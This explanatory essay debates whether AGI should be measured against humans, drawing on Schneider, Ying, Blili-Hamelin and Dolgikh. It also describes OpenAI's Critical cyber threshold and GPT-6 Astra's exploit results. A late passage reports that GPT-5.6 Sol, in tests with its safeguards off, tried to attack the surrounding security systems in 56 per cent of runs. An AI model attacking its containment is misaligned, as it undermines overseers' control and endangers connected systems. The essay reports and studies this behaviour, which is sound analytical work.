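In *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, Schneider (2024) uses "strict AGI" for a machine that behaves just as a normal human would on cognitive tasks. She also recognises a looser kind of general intelligence, which combines information from different senses and subjects and responds flexibly to new situations. Dogs and octopuses have it, and in her view so do chatbots.

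Schneider calls the chatbots "savant systems" because they combine abilities far beyond ours with serious deficits. They can write ten pages in seconds, but they make things up, and they tend to agree with users because users prefer replies that match their own views. To turn them into strict AGIs, developers would have to fix these deficits and also slow their writing and limit their recall to what a person can manage. Schneider can't see why anyone would impose those limits to satisfy a definition. She concludes that a machine could surpass people in every way without ever having been a strict AGI, and that people watching for a strict AGI could miss it.

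This argument works best against definitions that treat the human level as both a minimum and a maximum, as Turing's game does. Many other definitions set only a minimum, so a machine with superhuman recall can still qualify. But requiring the human level in every ability also has a drawback, because a machine doesn't meet the definition until its slowest ability reaches that level, and its most dangerous ability may get there first. For example, a machine might reach the human level at breaking into computers in 2026, at learning a job over several months in 2030, and at handling unfamiliar objects in 2035. It would meet the definition in 2035, nine years after it became able to attack a hospital's computers.

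Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare progress in AI to climbing a mountain. Everyone who reaches the top passes the three-quarters mark, but they don't all take the same path. Even if intelligence could be measured on a single scale, a machine could pass the human level with strengths and weaknesses very different from ours.

### A threshold for one dangerous ability

OpenAI took precautions with GPT-6 Astra without waiting for agreement about AGI. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for dangerous capabilities. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached that level, making it the first model to do so.

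A model counts as Critical if it meets either of two conditions, neither of which mentions general intelligence. One is that, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many important, well-defended systems and turn them into working attacks. The other is that it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into attacks. Its training data might have included those flaws, so OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. All 20 were in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. On this test, Astra succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In a test led by experts, it built an attack that ran commands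 on a computer when the browser opened a file.

OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its protections, and at first gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced cyber abilities. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the company warned that its safeguards could block ordinary users' legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security. Within a week of the announcement, the head of Nvidia declared that AGI had arrived, but none of these measures depended on whether he was right.

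A threshold for one ability protects only against dangers that somebody has thought of. It can also miss a danger that comes from several abilities combined, none of them above its own threshold. Someone still has to decide how many systems count as "many" and how well-defended they must be. In this case OpenAI wrote the conditions and judged whether its own model met them. A measure of general ability could still be useful as a warning of unlisted dangers, but it would be a poor reason to delay action on the listed ones.

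### Forecasts and research aims

Children can stack blocks years before they can do algebra, and hold a conversation years before they can write a program. If we expect machines to gain abilities in the same order, we will wrongly assume that a machine that can't clear a table is far from doing professional work. Astra can break into a well-defended browser, but it can't go into a stranger's kitchen and make coffee on its own. A forecast based on child development would also have put cleaners' jobs at risk before translators'.

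This is a special case of the assumption that AI advances along a single scale, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject. They find that assumption in the work of the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected narrow systems to broaden gradually, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who described a machine matching one person and later all of humanity. Comparisons with people can still help with forecasts within one field, as METR's time horizons do for software.

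The human standard may also influence what researchers try to build. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, argue that how people define the goal affects which projects attract money. They cite the AI researcher Rich Sutton, who wrote in 2019 that time spent building human-like processes into machines is time taken from general methods that improve with more computing power and tend to work much better. But they also cite the neuroscientist Christopher Summerfield, who thinks lessons from human thinking could produce more useful systems.

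A human standard is most likely to steer research towards imitation when it covers how a machine works. Ying and colleagues say that reproducing human errors may do harm in tasks where answers are simply right or wrong, such as proving theorems. A definition that only lists human tasks doesn't push researchers to copy human methods, but it may draw attention away from useful tasks that no human can do. That is one reason Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence was proposed.

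### What we lose without the comparison

Suppose a program misses 4 per cent of the fractures on a hospital's X-rays. That is alarming if the hospital's radiologists miss 1 per cent, but welcome if they miss 8 per cent. Without comparing the program with its radiologists, the hospital can count the program's mistakes but can't tell whether patients would be better off. To judge that, it would also have to consider the rest of a radiologist's job, such as deciding when to ask for another scan.

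Inflated claims about AI are easier to refute when they compare it with people. Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, has called ChatGPT "a better diagnostician than most doctors in the world". Mitchell objects in The Yale Review that such claims rest on benchmarks rather than long assessments in real-life settings. We can also ask which doctors Altman meant and whether they were allowed to examine the patients. He would have been much harder to prove wrong if he had said only that ChatGPT had a powerful medical intelligence of its own kind. A company could likewise dismiss any failure as a sign of strange intelligence, although Chilson and Schwitzgebel also warn against inferring broad ability from a few good results.

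Researchers can also check claims about a machine's abilities without comparing it with people. For example, GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones, which strongly suggested that it had seen the earlier problems.

People will go on comparing machines with humans, however, even if no one does it carefully. If a friend confidently summarizes a book, we assume she has read it, and we are usually right. Mitchell points out that language models can give equally confident summaries of books that don't exist. She thinks their fluency and use of "I" lead us to see them as individual minds. We could correct that impression by giving people and models the same list of real and invented titles and counting how often each answers "I don't know this book."

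Some comparisons with people also serve commercial interests. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, defended training models on copyrighted work by saying that he too reads textbooks and creates new knowledge. Mitchell replies that nobody could make this argument about a model they thought of as a library. Judging a model's abilities by a human standard gives us no reason to grant it a human reader's rights.

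### Human-level and human-like

Ying and colleagues distinguish a human-level system, which performs as well as people, from a human-like one, which also resembles them in its mistakes, its uncertainty and how its answers vary. The right comparison depends on the purpose, and some purposes don't require comparing the system with people at all.

| Purpose | What to compare with people |
|---|---|
| Replacing a worker | Results on the whole job, under the same conditions |
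| Working alongside people | How easily colleagues can predict its actions and mistakes |
| Standing in for people in a survey or product test | The spread of its answers |
| Studying the human mind | Its errors and doubts, and the steps behind its answers |
| Proving theorems or predicting protein shapes | Nothing, since we can check the answers themselves |
| Guarding against cyberattacks | Nothing, since we can check what it is able to break into |

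An ordinary accuracy score can favour the wrong system when the purpose is to simulate people. Suppose 60 per cent of the public find a joke funny. A model that always answers "funny" will agree with a randomly chosen person 60 per cent of the time, while one that answers "funny" at random in 60 per cent of cases will agree only 52 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). But the second model is the better substitute for an audience, because it reproduces the public's split in opinion, whereas the first would have every simulated person find the joke funny.

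Researchers who study the mind need more from a machine than a spread of answers that matches people's. Ying and colleagues use three levels of description from the neuroscientist David Marr: the problem a system solves, the steps it takes, and the physical material that carries them out. A machine may resemble us at one level and not at the others. Claude 3.5 Haiku solves the same addition problems as a schoolchild but uses different steps. That doesn't matter to an employer who only needs sums done, but it would make the model a poor guide to how children learn to carry the one.

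### Whose abilities count?

People who take humans as the standard still have to choose which humans and which abilities. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that this choice is partly social and political. "Intelligent" is what philosophers call a thick concept, a word that both describes and evaluates, as "healthy" does. A definition of AGI therefore expresses a view about which abilities are valuable.

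OpenAI's charter counts economically valuable work, which implies that other work matters less. DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman and his co-author Michael Bhaskar proposed testing whether a machine can turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* leaves out physical tasks without explaining why. In 2023 the researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig wrote that language models had already achieved the most important parts of AGI. Models of the time were bad at arithmetic and factual accuracy, which the two researchers apparently considered less important.

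How we measure work can decide whether a machine is judged to outperform people. Imagine a town with 100 carers who earn £20,000 a year each and 20 lawyers who earn £150,000 each. The carers earn £2 million in total and the lawyers £3 million. A machine that could do all of the lawyers' work and none of the carers' would be doing 60 per cent of the town's work if we measure it by pay, but only 17 per cent if we count workers. It would therefore outperform people at "most" work only if we measure by pay. Both measures leave out unpaid work, such as parents looking after their own children.

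Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object that technical experts and powerful companies make these choices, while the people most likely to be harmed by AI have little say. They think publishing the experts' reasons is not enough, since most people lack the specialist knowledge to work out an alternative. They suggest methods such as citizens' assemblies, in which a group of ordinary people debates an issue to influence public opinion and policy. They also warn that once institutions organise money and staff around a measure, it becomes hard to change, as has happened with university rankings.

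No experiment can tell us whether caring for children should count. Choosing the tasks and an acceptable level of performance therefore requires value judgements, but measuring the results does not. A citizens' assembly could decide that a test must include care work, but it couldn't help establish whether a robot can lift a patient safely. Dropping the human reference wouldn't avoid value judgements either, because someone still has to choose the weights in a formula like Legg and Hutter's. The need for these judgements is a stronger objection to a single label than to separate results for each kind of work. With separate results, carers and lawyers could see what a machine can do in their own jobs without first agreeing on whose job matters more.

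### Machines whose goals differ from ours

In *The Trap of Presumed Equivalence*, Dolgikh (2024) argues against measuring AGI on the human scale at all. The trap is to presume that a machine intelligence will resemble ours because we created it. He starts from the idea that a general intelligence must succeed consistently in every situation it meets. In a complicated world, no designer can describe all those situations in advance, so the system has to try changes to itself and keep the ones that work.

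Dolgikh then claims that outside restrictions hold such a system back. Let *V* be all the changes it could make, *R* the smaller set that its makers allow, and Ω a measure of its success. Then

max<sub>*V*</sub> Ω ≥ max<sub>*R*</sub> Ω

because the best option in the full set is at least as good as the best in any part of it. Forming intentions is an effective way to handle complex tasks, so a system that develops freely will probably start to form its own. It will also reinterpret its original purpose as circumstances change. Since machines adapt faster than people, any initial difference between their goals and ours will grow. *Beyond the Imitation Game*, a summary of the argument for general readers, proposes that we stop asking whether machines are like us and ask where they are heading.

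The inequality is correct, but it supports less than Dolgikh needs. The two sides are equal whenever the restriction leaves the best option available, and the inequality doesn't account for how hard that option is to find. Suppose there are 1,000 possible changes, ten of which are good, and the system has time to try ten at random. It will find a good one about one time in ten. If its makers first rule out 900 of the bad ones, it will succeed about two times in three. Restrictions can therefore make a system more successful if whoever sets them knows something about the problem.

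Some evidence also suggests that ability and restraint can improve together. OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking tasks and watched whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. With its usual safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56 per cent of the tests that simulated the original conditions, while Astra, the more capable hacker, never did. OpenAI was testing its own models, and good behaviour in a test doesn't guarantee good behaviour elsewhere.

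Even if machines' goals differ from ours, we could still compare their abilities with ours, just as a burglar and a locksmith may be equally good at opening locks. Bostrom holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that this depends on treating intelligence purely as a means of achieving goals. If we also counted the ability to judge which goals are worth pursuing as part of intelligence, a machine with terrible goals would be less intelligent for having them.

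Dolgikh's argument is a good reason not to infer a machine's values from its results on human tests, but a weaker reason to stop comparing machines with people. He describes a growing distance between human and artificial intelligence, and nobody could tell that it was growing without some way of measuring machines against people.

The same caution applies to moral standing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that if intelligence matters for its own sake, a machine very unlike us could be intelligent in a way that matters morally. But perhaps intelligence matters only because the intelligent beings we know are also sentient (able to feel) or belong to a moral community. A machine might be intelligent without being sentient or belonging to such a community.
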